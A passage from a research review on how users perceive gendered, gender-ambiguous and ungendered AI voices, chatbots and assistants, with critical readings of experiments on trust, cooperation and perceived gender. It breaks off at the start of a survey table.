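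Experimenters have used pitch shifts of around two or three semitones, but these would not bring a male voice at 110 hertz or a female voice at 210 hertz into the ambiguous range. Raising the male voice by two semitones gives about 123 hertz, and lowering the female voice by three gives about 177 hertz. The two voices start about 11 semitones apart, so each would have to move by between five and six to meet in the middle, near 152 hertz.

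Large pitch shifts make a voice sound worse, so it helps to start with one that is already near the midpoint between typical male and female voices. In a study that *Breaking the Binary* covers, Parviainen and Søndergaard lowered a woman's voice from 168 to 153 hertz, a drop of less than two semitones. Q's makers started with a man's voice and raised it to 160 hertz.

But pitch alone doesn't determine which gender people hear. The throat and mouth have resonances, called formants, that help give a voice its timbre. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so women's formants are about 15 to 20 percent higher than men's. If engineers lower the pitch of a woman's voice but not its formants, the result may sound like a woman speaking unusually low. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment with single syllables in which listeners could judge gender from timbre alone, and relied on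 pitch only when the timbre was ambiguous.

Some voices that researchers have accepted as gender-ambiguous are well outside the ambiguous range of pitch. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) collected six voices that had passed earlier user tests. One, Fable, averages 124 hertz, close to a typical man's pitch, and another, Mini, averages 249 hertz, which is high even for a woman.

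People also differ in speaking style, including intonation, pace and pauses. To test whether style matters, Koutsogiannaki and colleagues took transport announcements read by Bella, a female synthetic voice, and used voice-conversion software to combine her delivery with the timbre of a male voice, either Taylor or James. They then raised the pitch by three or four semitones, towards 170 hertz. For comparison, they raised the pitch of Taylor's and James's own speech by the same amount.

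The 35 listeners classified the pitch-shifted James voice much as they classified ordinary male voices, but they placed the James voice with Bella's delivery between the male and female voices. The Taylor voice sounded less masculine to begin with, so shifting its pitch made it somewhat ambiguous, but giving it Bella's delivery made it more so. Everyone heard the converted voices first and the pitch-shifted ones at least five days later, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

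Another method is to blend speakers. A speech synthesis model can represent each speaker's voice as a list of numbers, and engineers can average the numbers for men and women to get a voice in between. This may also average their speaking styles. But blending takes a lot of data. One team used more than 1,000 hours of recordings, whereas the conversion method needs about 20 minutes from the target speaker.

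### Trust, warmth and interruptions

In *Female by Default?*, Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein (2021) tested whether people trust an assistant less when its voice is gender-ambiguous. Using 234 participants and two tasks, they varied the voice's gender and pitch, and made an ambiguous version by lowering a female Google voice by three semitones. Trust in the ambiguous voice did not differ significantly from trust in the gendered ones, which the researchers see as a sign of its commercial potential.

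The five voices were a female and a male voice, each at two pitches, and the ambiguous one. If each person heard only one voice and the groups were equal, about 47 people heard the ambiguous voice. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations between that voice and the other four combined, or 0.58 between it and any one of them. A large loss of trust is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

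Women trusted the ambiguous voice more than men did, and found it friendlier and more polite. It's less clear whether listeners stereotyped it. According to *Breaking the Binary*, they did not associate it with feminine traits such as being delicate or family-oriented. Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang, in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, say the same experiment found implicit biases similar to those for the female voice.

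Mahmood and Huang ran their own comparison, in which they could also observe behaviour. Their 40 participants, 21 women and 19 men, each did six shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker that an experimenter controlled from behind a partition. In every task the assistant made a planned mistake, confusing two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", then corrected it and either apologised or offered a $10 credit. The assistant's voice was female, male or ambiguous, and each participant encountered all six combinations of voice and response.

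Participants rated the female voice as warmer than the ambiguous one (4.03 against 3.79 on a five-point scale) and more competent than the male one (4.00 against 3.83). The voice made no significant difference to their satisfaction with how the assistant handled the error. Mahmood and Huang suggest that an ambiguous voice could weaken the association between assistants and feminine warmth. But participants also rated the ambiguous voice the least humanlike of the three (2.59, against 2.96 for the male voice and 3.36 for the female one), so it may have seemed less warm because it sounded robotic rather than because its gender was ambiguous.

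The voice meant to be gender-ambiguous leaned masculine. It was a male voice raised by two semitones, and 16 people in a pilot study rated it 3.25 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). In the main experiment it scored 3.93, about as close to the male voice's 4.89 as to the midpoint. Many participants probably heard it as a slightly odd male voice.

Men interrupted the assistant during its mistake in 19.8% of tasks and women in 9.6%, with no significant difference between the voices. Other interruptions were rare. With the ambiguous voice, they averaged 0.08 per task when the assistant apologised and 0.33 when it offered credit. Mahmood and Huang think this shows that an apology from an ambiguous voice can encourage politeness, but a few impatient participants could have produced the difference.

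They also report that men preferred apologetic female assistants to apologetic male ones. They inferred this from a count of non-verbal reactions such as smiles, laughs, nods and frowns. Men averaged 1.47 reactions per task when a female voice apologised and 0.61 when a male voice did. One man laughed six times with the apologetic female assistant and once with the male one, but laughing at an apology isn't obviously a sign of preferring the assistant. The result fits the pattern in experiments with ordinary female and male voices, where men reacted to a machine's gender more than women did.

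A sample of 40 gives more statistical power here than in many of the robot experiments, because each person heard every voice. The design can reliably detect an average difference between two voices of about 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the difference across people. For the 19 men alone, the figure is nearly 0.7. The number of tests is a bigger problem. Leaving aside the ratings of gender and humanlikeness, 28 tests involved the voice's gender, and five were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Some of the effects are probably real, but none survives a standard correction for that many tests, so it would be unwise to base the choice of a product's voice on any one of them.

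*Gender-ambiguous voices and social disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) reports five much larger preregistered studies, with 3,684 adults in total. People rated products less favourably when the narrator describing them had an ambiguous voice than when the voice was clearly male or female. The researchers attribute this to unease at not being able to tell the speaker's gender, and they trace the unease mainly to unfamiliarity, which more exposure could overcome.

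This doesn't contradict Tolmeijer's result, because that experiment could have missed a modest effect, and rating a product is different from trusting the speaker. Still, a user who thinks less of a boiler because Beacon described it might also be slower to take Beacon's advice on repairing it. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the disadvantage should be largest when the user first hears Beacon and then fade.

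The smaller studies in *Breaking the Binary* had mixed results. Jestin and colleagues found that 18 people considered an ambiguous voice more artificial and less desirable than a male one. In a study by Lopatovska and colleagues, 26 of 65 people preferred an ambiguous voice to a gendered one. The 20 listeners in a study by Kuch and colleagues rated ambiguous human voices as more humanlike than gendered synthetic ones. As in experiments with female and male voices, listeners may therefore be reacting more to poor speech synthesis than to gender.

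### What people think they are hearing

Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested whether listeners hear an ambiguous voice as ambiguous. Their 343 German-speaking participants tried an assistant called Kim, a name that Germans give to both sexes. Kim had a male, female or ambiguous voice and told them a fact about airplanes, love or penguins. The researchers made all three voices by changing the pitch and formants of one synthetic voice, so speaking style didn't vary between them.

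Of the 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice, only 20% chose the midpoint of the scale, which meant "neither" or "I cannot judge", while 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female. Most of those who leaned either way chose "rather male" or "rather female", whereas about 90% of those who heard a gendered voice chose the extremes. So most people assigned Kim a gender, but without much conviction. The lean towards male could be chance, since 90 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one among the 90 people who leaned either way about one time in six.

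The topic an assistant discusses might affect whether listeners hear an ambiguous voice as male or female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that the topic they assigned had no significant effect on the voice's perceived gender. But listeners who saw the topic as female rated the voice about two points more female, on a five-point scale, than listeners who saw it as male. The researchers conclude that the perceived gender of the topic influences the perceived gender of the voice.

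The voice could also have influenced how people rated the topic, since they rated both. Someone who heard a woman talking about airplanes may have decided that airplanes were a less male topic. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the topic on the voice. Listeners rated love only 1.2 points more female than airplanes. Even if the topic influences the voice as strongly as the ratings suggest, switching from airplanes to love would change the voice's perceived gender by only about half a standard deviation. With about 38 people per topic, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.64 standard deviations or more.

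Listeners also rated Kim's traits. On communal traits, the ambiguous voice fell between the male and female ones. On agentic traits, it scored lowest, at 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for the male voice and 3.25 for the female one. Only the difference from the female voice was statistically significant, and barely so. If that difference is real, an ambiguous voice may seem slightly less capable than either alternative.

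Other teams have also measured how people hear voices designed to be ambiguous. Two of Q's producers said that half of 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous, and the rest split evenly between male and female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt also report that 64% of the 50 people who judged the neutral robot in *Why Should We Gender?*, the study of trust in robots across occupations, thought it was male. Its makers had adjusted the pitch of its voice but not the formants.

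| Ambiguous voice | How its makers produced it | What listeners heard |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Male voice raised to 160 hertz | 50% ambiguous, 25% male, 25% female |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Female voice lowered by three semitones | 58% male, 42% female |
| Mahmood and Huang | Male voice raised by two semitones | 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine) |
| Mooshammer and Etzrodt | Pitch and formants adjusted | 46% male, 34% female, 20% neither |
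| Robot in *Why Should We Gender?* | Pitch adjusted | 64% male, 30% neither |

The robot studies suggested that people who assign a gender to a neutral machine would more often choose male. Listeners did judge most of these voices to be more male than female, but Q was an exception, the difference for Kim's voice could be chance, and Mahmood and Huang's voice was made from a man's. People who heard the robot also saw its body. The evidence for a masculine default is therefore weaker for voices alone than for robots.

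The starting voice seems to matter as much as the method. Lowering a female voice by three semitones made it sound male to most listeners in Tolmeijer's study. When Mahmood and Huang lowered a different female voice by the same amount, their pilot listeners still found it slightly feminine. A company would therefore have to test its assistant's voice on its own users.

Listeners' own gender identity may also affect how readily they classify an ambiguous voice as male or female. Hope and Lilley (2021) found that people whose identity goes beyond man or woman started from a more neutral baseline and, like women, were less inclined to sort the voices this way. Mooshammer and Etzrodt found no effect of the listener's gender, but their final sample included only men and women.

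Torre and colleagues (2023) made several ambiguous voices, some by blending speakers and one by lowering a female Amazon voice to about 135 hertz. In an online study with 62 people, an ambiguous voice made participants less likely to assign a gender to a robot, even when the robot had stereotypically masculine or feminine attributes. On average, participants rated the voice as slightly feminine but close to neutral.

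In a 2025 study, Martina De Cet and colleagues played participants a voice and asked them to sketch the robot they thought it belonged to, in various occupations. Those who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to give their robot a gender than those who heard a masculine or feminine one. In a 2026 follow-up, people built physical prototypes instead. In *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, De Cet (2026) concludes from the two studies that ambiguous voices lead to less clearly gendered robots, but that people still tend to make them male.

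These results are encouraging for designers who want people to think less about a machine's gender, but they don't show that people stereotype the machine less. Someone might draw a robot without breasts or broad shoulders and still doubt that it can fix a boiler. De Cet lists the effect on stereotyping as a question for future research.

### Who likes ambiguous voices

Preferences for robot voices probably vary between countries. When De Cet interviewed people for an earlier project, Swedish participants objected to female voices for cleaning robots because such voices reinforce stereotypes, and some asked for a gender-neutral voice. Italian participants described female voices as kinder and more pleasant for robots in supporting roles.

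Designers often defend ambiguous voices as more inclusive of non-binary people, who don't identify exclusively as men or women. The two main studies of non-binary people's views on such voices appear to contradict each other.

*Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century* (Danielescu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team developed a voice called Sam with the help of non-binary and transgender people. The team recorded an actor whose speech ranged from masculine to feminine, and made several synthetic voices from the recordings. Twenty-six non-binary people rated how non-binary and how natural the voices sounded, and whether they felt comfortable with such a voice representing them. The team revised the voice and consulted another 25.

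A final survey of 1,010 people compared the non-binary voice with a masculine and a feminine voice. About a tenth of the participants were neither exclusively male nor exclusively female, and this group rated the non-binary voice higher on trust and intelligence than the other two. The sample as a whole liked it less than the gendered voices. Men tended to prefer the masculine voice and women the feminine one, though between 23% and 36% of people in each group had no preference.

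In the second study, *Hearing Ambiguity*, 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the UK listened to six ambiguous voices. Each voice introduced itself as a robot tour guide in a clip of about eight seconds. The non-binary participants trusted the voices less than the men and women did. Sam, one of the six voices, received the lowest average trust rating across all participants.

| Voice | Accent | Trust (0 to 6) | Humanlikeness (0 to 6) |
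|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | British | 5.34 | 5.42 |
| Blue | American | 4.47 | 3.38 |
| Can_2 | American | 4.26 | 2.73 |
| Can_1 | American | 4.10 | 2.09 |
| Mini | Indian | 3.93 | 2.75 |
| Sam | American | 3.72 | 1.84 |

The studies seem to conflict mainly because they make different comparisons. Danielescu and colleagues compared how the same group of people rated an ambiguous voice and gendered ones. The later team compared how different groups rated ambiguous voices. Suppose non-binary listeners rate their trust in Sam at 3.5 and in an ordinary male voice at 3.0, while men rate their trust in Sam at 3.8 and in the male voice at 4.5. Non-binary listeners would then trust Sam more than they trust the male voice, as in the first study, but less than men trust Sam, as in the second.

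The second study included no female or male voice, so its result may have little to do with ambiguity. Non-binary participants may be more critical of synthetic voices in general. The difference between the groups was also small, with the listener's gender explaining about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with about 21% for the choice of voice.

The comparison voices also differed. In 2023 people compared Sam with two gendered voices, but in 2025 they heard it alongside other ambiguous voices that they found more humanlike. The listeners were in the UK, and their clear favourite, Fable, was the only voice with a British accent. They generally trusted the more human-sounding voices more, so Sam's low score may reflect its robotic sound and American accent more than its gender.

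The researchers suggest that non-binary participants disliked the voices because they didn't feel represented by them. That could explain their dislike of the other five voices, but it fits Sam less well because non-binary people helped to shape it. The researchers report no interaction between the voice and the listener's gender, so there is no sign that non-binary participants made an exception for Sam. Consulting the people a voice is meant to represent may make it better than the gendered alternatives, but it doesn't make up for poor synthesis.

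What listeners know about a voice may also affect how much they trust it. The researchers told half the participants in advance that the voices were ambiguous. In the statistical results, non-binary people who were not told trusted the voices less than every other group, including non-binary people who were told. The paper's discussion gives the opposite account, that telling non-binary people about the ambiguity made them more critical. If the statistics are right, some non-binary participants were more forgiving once they knew the ambiguity was deliberate. The same effect could have helped Sam in 2023, if the people in the final survey knew what the voice was for.

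The 2023 result can still be right. Non-binary users might well choose Sam over an ordinary female or male voice, but switch as soon as a company offered an ambiguous voice that sounded human.

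## Text experiments that label an AI female, male, non-binary or without gender

The makers of a text assistant can give it a gender with a single word, such as a name or a pronoun, or leave gender out. Researchers can therefore change the word in an experiment and keep everything else the same. Changing a pronoun doesn't make one version sound more robotic or look stronger or friendlier than another, as changing a voice or body can. In the robot experiment by Rea and colleagues, calling the robot "he" or "she" was enough to change the gender people perceived, even though they could see the robot. In text, the word may be the only cue to gender that users get.

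### A game with labelled partners

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports the most informative experiment of this kind, which measured what people did as well as what they thought. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation between people whose interests partly conflict. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, which this version called "go team" and "go solo". Each player scored 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 100 and the cooperator got the lowest score possible in the game.

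A player may defect to get 100 points instead of 70 when they expect the partner to cooperate, which the researchers call exploitation, or out of distrust, to avoid the worst score when they expect the partner to defect. To tell these motives apart, the researchers also asked participants what they thought the partner would do. The method is imperfect because it counts a selfish player who expects the partner to defect as distrustful.

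The 402 participants were adults in the UK, 223 women and 179 men, who had passed a quiz on the rules. After two practice rounds they played eight more, each with a new partner. Supposedly, four partners were humans and four were AI bots. Within each group, one partner had the label "male", one "female", one "non-binary/fluid" and one "does not identify with a gender". Participants met the partners in random order and saw each partner's label throughout the round. They were paid for their points, with an average bonus of £3.91.

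The partners were fictional and a computer picked their moves at random, so differences in how participants treated partners with different labels can't have come from how the partners played.

Across human and AI partners combined, participants cooperated with female-labelled partners 58.6% of the time and with male-labelled partners 39.7% of the time. Exploitation made up 48.6% of defections against female-labelled partners and 18.4% of those against male-labelled partners.

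Participants exploited their partners in about 20% of their choices with female-labelled partners (0.414 × 0.486) and about 11% with male-labelled partners (0.603 × 0.184). This difference is large, but smaller than the difference in the share of defections that were exploitative, which was more than two and a half times as high with female-labelled partners (48.6% against 18.4%). Participants defected less often with female-labelled partners, in 41.4% of rounds compared with 60.3% for male-labelled partners.

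Participants could exploit a partner only if they expected that partner to cooperate, so the exploitation rate depends partly on how many participants expected cooperation. Among those who cooperated with a female-labelled partner, 90.2% expected the partner to cooperate too, compared with 73.0% for a male-labelled partner. Counting both these cooperators and the exploiters, 73% of participants expected cooperation from a female-labelled partner and 40% from a male-labelled one.

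| Label (human and AI partners pooled) | Participants cooperated | Exploitation, as share of defections | Exploitation, as share of all choices | Participants expected cooperation | Of those, share who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 48.6% | 20% | 73% | 28% |
| Male | 39.7% | 18.4% | 11% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 44.8% | 22% | 66% | 34% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 48.8% | 36.7% | 19% | 61% | 31% |

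Participants who expected their partner to cooperate defected 28% of the time, whether the partner was labelled female or male. Participants therefore seem to have exploited more "female" partners because they expected more of them to cooperate, not because they were more willing to take advantage of them. The figures look more like a flattering stereotype that some people used to their advantage than like the contempt suggested by the headline "people exploit female AI". The calculation isn't proof, because the people who expected a male-labelled partner to cooperate may have been unusually trusting.

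The expectation fits the stereotype of women as communal, but it greatly exaggerated the real difference. Participants' expectations of female-labelled and male-labelled partners differed by 33 percentage points. In the same experiment, women cooperated in about 52% of rounds and men in about 45%, a difference of 7 points.

### The AI partners alone

Half of those choices concerned supposedly human partners, but people applied the same stereotype about cooperation to bots.

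| Label | Cooperation with human partners | Cooperation with AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants cooperated with the female-labelled AI nearly 15 percentage points more often than with the male-labelled one. Each rate is based on 402 choices, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 0.3 standard deviations, and many of the robot experiments would have been too small to detect a gap of that size. The gap between female-labelled and male-labelled human partners was wider, at 23 points, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

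The supplement to the 2024 preprint of *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* reports the reasons for defecting against AI partners separately. Exploitation accounted for 53.6% of defections against the female-labelled AI and 25.0% of those against the male-labelled AI, or about 24% and 15% of all choices. Participants exploited human partners less under either label, in about 16% of choices when the partner was labelled female and 7% when the partner was labelled male.

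The abstract adds that participants distrusted male-labelled AIs more than male-labelled humans, but in the supplement's figures, distrust accounted for a smaller share of defections against male-labelled AIs (75%) than against male-labelled humans (88%). Perhaps people think of selfishness as a male trait but don't think a bot can be quite as selfish as a man.

In this experiment, women cooperated with 61% of female-labelled AIs and 44% of male-labelled ones, and men with 48% and 36%. The gap was slightly wider for women, whereas in several experiments with robots and voices, men reacted to a machine's gender more than women did.

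### How far the result applies to an assistant

The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing each other, and that each bot then had to identify as a gender "based on their experience with the game". A participant could reasonably take the bot's gender label as a clue to how it played. A company that calls its assistant Paul gives no such clue, so the name might have a weaker effect than the label did.

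Each participant also saw all four labels in quick succession, on otherwise identical partners. That draws attention to gender and lets people guess what the experiment is about, as seeing two robot heads with different hair does. If each participant had seen only one label, it might have mattered less.

Bazazi and colleagues list two other limitations. Participants played only once with each partner, so they could not revise a first impression. They also all lived in the UK, and willingness to cooperate with bots varies between countries.

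Cooperating in this game isn't deference either, because nobody received advice or had to judge whether a partner was competent. The game measures something closer to affective trust, which matters less when a user and an assistant share a goal, such as fixing a leaking boiler. It would matter more if the assistant earned a commission for recommending a plumber. A user who expects men to be more selfish might then become suspicious of Paul's recommendation sooner than Emma's.

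### "No gender" is also a label

Participants cooperated 48.5% of the time with the bot that "does not identify with a gender", roughly midway between the rates for the female-labelled and male-labelled bots. If they had treated it as male, the rate should have been close to 40%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so the explicit label probably stopped at least some people from treating the bot as male by default.

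But this bot still had a gender label. People use the phrase "does not identify with a gender" about themselves, so it suggests that the bot has an identity and has considered the question. Beacon's notice, which states that a piece of software has no gender, might come across differently. If an assistant's makers never mention gender, users may supply one, as *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) found with ChatGPT. The result for this bot therefore suggests that telling users an AI has no gender can put it somewhere between female and male in their expectations, but it doesn't show what happens when designers don't mention gender.

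Participants met one unlabelled bot, in a practice round that the researchers didn't analyse. The totals in the preprint's supplement imply that about 56% cooperated with it, about the same share as with the female-labelled AI. The comparison is unfair, though, because everyone met this bot in one of their first two rounds, and mutual cooperation declined slightly as the experiment went on.

In Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI*, Jurgis Karpus describes the dilemma that humanlike features can encourage people to cooperate with AI but may also transfer gender bias to it. The experiment is good evidence for the transfer of bias. On cooperation, the researchers note that participants cooperated with AIs almost as much as with humans (47.8% against 50.7%), unlike in earlier studies, and suggest that the gender labels made the bots seem more human.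 They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation. The practice round showed no sign that adding a gender raised cooperation, so a company may not have to choose between encouraging cooperation and avoiding bias.

### AI managers with a pronoun or a face

Han and colleagues ran a much larger pair of experiments that included a version with no gender cue. Teams of three solved a picture puzzle online, after which an AI manager supposedly chose the best player for a 50p bonus, though the choice was actually random. Participants then rated the manager's fairness, competence and trustworthiness, its suitability as a leader and as a teammate, and their own willingness to work with it again.

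In the text experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of a manager that began with "She", "He" or "The manager". It presented the manager either as a confident problem-solver or as someone who struggled with complex problems and gave in to opposition. The manager's gender made no significant difference to any of the six ratings, whichever of these two portrayals participants read and whether or not they won the bonus.

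A small sample probably doesn't explain this null result. With about 386 people for each version, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, and it would almost certainly have detected one of 0.3, the size of the effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The wording "the manager" is also a better test of leaving gender unmentioned than the label "does not identify with a gender", and people rated it about the same as "she" and "he".

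Winning or losing the bonus affected participants' ratings much more than the manager's pronoun did, explaining between 5% and 8% of the variation in each rating. The description of the manager's competence explained about 1% of the variation in four of the ratings, and it mattered mainly to people who had lost. People who have just missed out on money because of a manager's decision have a reason to ask whether the manager is competent, and the description, unlike the pronoun, helped them judge that.

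In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead of a description. To make the female and male faces, the researchers asked 152 other people to pick from pairs of blurry faces, choosing, for example, the one that looked more like a highly competent woman. They then averaged the chosen faces into a single picture. They made the gender-ambiguous faces by blending the female and male ones.

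Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, with ambiguous faces in between. The advantage was small, explaining less than 1% of the variation in either rating, and appeared mainly among people who had won the bonus. It contradicts the stereotype that men are more competent.

The researchers conclude that faces trigger gender bias where text does not. That may be right, but the two experiments also grouped participants differently. In the text experiment, the researchers compared the genders they had assigned. In the face experiment, people disagreed about which faces looked male or female, so the researchers grouped participants by the gender they perceived. Participants reported this after hearing about the bonus and just before rating the manager, so those who were pleased with the manager might have seen a softer, more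 feminine face. Because the researchers couldn't randomly assign what people perceived, the face may not have caused the difference in ratings.

The people who saw a face also had no written description of the manager's abilities. Gender may have mattered to them because they had less information about the manager, rather than because they saw a face. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show some participants both the face and the description.

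An earlier experiment with the same puzzle found the opposite bias. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) assigned 556 Americans a human or AI manager, shown with a picture and presented as male, female or without a specified gender. Before the managers chose winners, participants had no strong preference. Afterwards, winners rated male managers more highly, and ratings fell most among people whom a female AI manager had passed over.

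The later study deserves more weight. Cui and Yasseri divided their participants among six kinds of manager, then by whether they won the bonus and by their own gender. If the groups were about equal, only about 30 men and 30 women were denied the bonus by a female AI manager. The main analysis also compared each group with people who had won the bonus from a male human manager. A low score for the female AI therefore combines the effects of losing, dealing with an AI and gender. AI managers of unspecified gender also scored significantly lower in this comparison when they gave no bonus, which suggests that losing explains much of the result.

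### Chatbots with a name or an avatar

Other researchers have tested chatbots that make recommendations or help with a task, which are more like assistants than a manager who hands out money is. Nearly all of these studies asked participants for ratings. *The effect of gender stereotypes on artificial intelligence recommendations* (Ahn, Kim and Sung, 2022) found that participants rated a male AI as more competent and a female one as warmer, in line with the classic stereotype. The effect of the AI's gender on how people responded to a recommendation also depended on whether the product was utilitarian (bought for use) or hedonic (bought for pleasure). Social role theory predicts this kind of interaction, though people who view a recommendation favourably may not buy the product.

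Pfeuffer, Benlian and colleagues (2019) found nearly the reverse for competence. Their participants judged conversational agents with female cues to be more competent than those with male cues, even in mathematics and finance, which people stereotypically associate with men. The researchers call this counterintuitive. It is the third case, after the feminine-looking managers and the voice that made calls to new mothers, in which a female machine seemed more competent. Designers who choose a male persona to make a chatbot look capable are relying on a stereotype that researchers can't reproduce consistently.

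Female personas do seem to come across as warmer and more human. Borau and colleagues concluded in 2021 that giving bots a female gender makes them seem more human and makes people more accepting of AI. But expectations about women explain the Prisoner's Dilemma results better than apparent humanness does. People exploit humans less than bots, so they might be kinder to a bot that seems human. However, participants favoured the female label even more strongly when the partner was supposedly human, and a human partner doesn't need a gender to seem human.

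Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender effect in human–machine communication*, also found a preference for female chatbots. They asked students to imagine consulting an online shop's chatbot about a shirt size, and showed them robot-like faces called Lily or William. The students said they were more willing to use Lily, whatever their own gender. Only 31 students took part, and none exchanged a message with either chatbot. They may have preferred Lily for her face rather than her gender, because the researchers made the faces from photographs of different people.

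Han and colleagues write that gender stereotypes often fail to appear when the cues are as weak as they are in a text-only chat, citing a 2022 experiment by Bastiansen, Kroon and Araujo on gender and gendered language in chatbots. Elsewhere they cite the same work when they say that people often see female AI as warmer but less competent. Both statements can be true if the stereotype exists but a name in a chat window rarely brings it out.

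*How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha, 2025) came closest to testing Emma, Paul and Beacon. The researchers asked 198 German speakers to choose a co-worker for a project with help from a chatbot, which was called Pia, called Tom, or had no name. Unlike Ding's students, these participants talked to the chatbot and got information they needed from it before rating their trust in it. Average trust was 3.89 for both Pia and Tom, and 3.90 for the unnamed chatbot.

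With about 66 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between Pia and Tom is about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so a large effect is very unlikely but a small one is possible. Pia and Tom also introduced themselves with a recorded voice, a stronger gender cue than a name alone, and the study still found no difference. The participants' own gender didn't change the result.

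| Experiment | People | Gender cue | What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazazi and colleagues | 402 | Written label | Behaviour: cooperation for money | 55% cooperation with female label, 40% with male |
| Han and colleagues, text | 1,157 | Pronoun | Ratings after a decision | None |
| Han and colleagues, faces | 1,348 | Face | Ratings after a decision | Feminine faces slightly more competent and trustworthy |
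| Cui and Yasseri | 556 | Label and picture | Ratings after a decision | Female AI rated down most by people who lost |
| Brünker and colleagues | 198 | Name and spoken introduction | Trust rating after a task | None |
| Ding and colleagues | 31 | Name and face | Stated intention to use | Female preferred |

Only Bazazi and colleagues observed behaviour, and none of the six experiments measured whether people follow a chatbot's advice. The prediction that gender affects deference inconsistently therefore remains untested for text assistants.

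### Whether a label would outlast a useful conversation

People can use a written label, like a robot's hair or voice, to guess what a machine will be like, and they apply the same stereotype. They expected a "female" bot to be cooperative, just as they expected a robot with a female body to be communal. The label's influence on behaviour is more surprising, because the robot studies suggested that gender affects trait ratings more than trust. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants mostly cooperated if they expected their partner to cooperate and defected if they didn't, so a guess about how selfish the partner was could change their move.

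Participants in that game also had no other information. People who read about a manager referred to as "her" or "him" also saw a description of the manager's abilities and the result of a decision, and the pronoun didn't affect their ratings. Participants rated Pia and Tom after getting their help with a task, and the names didn't affect those ratings either. This pattern fits the better-information view, which predicts that gender matters most when people know least. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments also measured different things. Nobody seems to have followed the same people as they got to know a labelled chatbot.

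On this evidence, the effect of a name would probably wear off during a long and useful conversation about a boiler. By the tenth message, the user has seen whether the assistant asks sensible questions and whether the leak has slowed. A name at the top of a chat window is also easy to stop noticing, whereas a voice repeats its gender cue with every sentence.

A false expectation could last longer if users act on it in ways that hide evidence against it. Suppose someone playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma defects in the first round because their partner is labelled "male". A partner who copies the other player's last move will then defect too, and seem to confirm the suspicion. A chatbot named Paul wouldn't retaliate, but a user who doubts that it means well might leave out details or end the conversation early, and so get worse advice.

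Some advice is also hard to check. A user can see whether a pipe has stopped leaking, but not whether the assistant recommended the best plumber or the one that pays the highest commission. Even a long conversation may provide little evidence of the assistant's motives in such cases, so the user could keep relying on a first guess about whether Emma or Paul can be trusted.

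## What gender users give a text assistant that has none

Many text assistants have no stated gender. ChatGPT's name isn't a woman's or a man's, and someone who only types to it sees no face and hears no voice. In the robot studies, people often assigned a gender, usually male, to a supposedly neutral machine, but those robots had humanlike bodies that may have looked masculine. Surveys about ChatGPT have mostly found the same lean towards male. Their estimates of how many people see a gender at all vary widely, apparently mainly because researchers asked the question in different ways.

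### Male, if people have to choose

For *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim ran five preregistered studies with 1,552 people. In the first, 501 people watched a one-minute video of ChatGPT giving information, drafting an email, helping with code or summarising a news article. Half then had to say whether they perceived it as male or female, and 75% said male. The others answered on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and on average leaned towards male by about 0.4 standard deviations. (The scale's printed labels would make that average slightly female, but they are probably the wrong way round, since the people who chose between two options clearly favoured male.)

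Wong and Kim left out the midpoint on purpose, because people with a faint impression of gender could have hidden it by choosing the middle. This is a sensible way to find out which way people lean, but it doesn't show how many would lean either way if they could choose the middle.

Their second study gives a better idea of that. Another 201 people watched ChatGPT explain Hegel's philosophy. Of the roughly half who could answer "male", "neutral" or "female", 93% chose "neutral", 7% "male" and nobody "female". The rest used a seven-point scale, and their average was a tenth of a point to the male side of the midpoint. That difference was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. Judging by the totals for all five studies, only about 20 of these 201 people leaned either way.

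In the third and fourth studies, 550 people gave ChatGPT a human first name and then said which gender they associated with the name. About 70% chose a name they considered male. The most popular was Chad, probably because it sounds like "chat", but men's names were still more common when the researchers excluded names beginning with "Ch". Participants had little chance to avoid assigning a gender, as in the survey where people named robots shown in pictures.

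Across all the studies, 71% of the participants who didn't give a neutral answer saw ChatGPT as male. The researchers had planned to exclude neutral answers, and the figure is a fair summary of which way people lean, but the share of all participants who saw ChatGPT as male was lower.

For *What gender do you associate with ChatGPT?*, Aumais asked 588 people a similar question in January 2024, mostly through social media. "Neutral / No gender" was the middle of seven options. The percentages in the table include the neutral answers.

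| Question | People | Male | Female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
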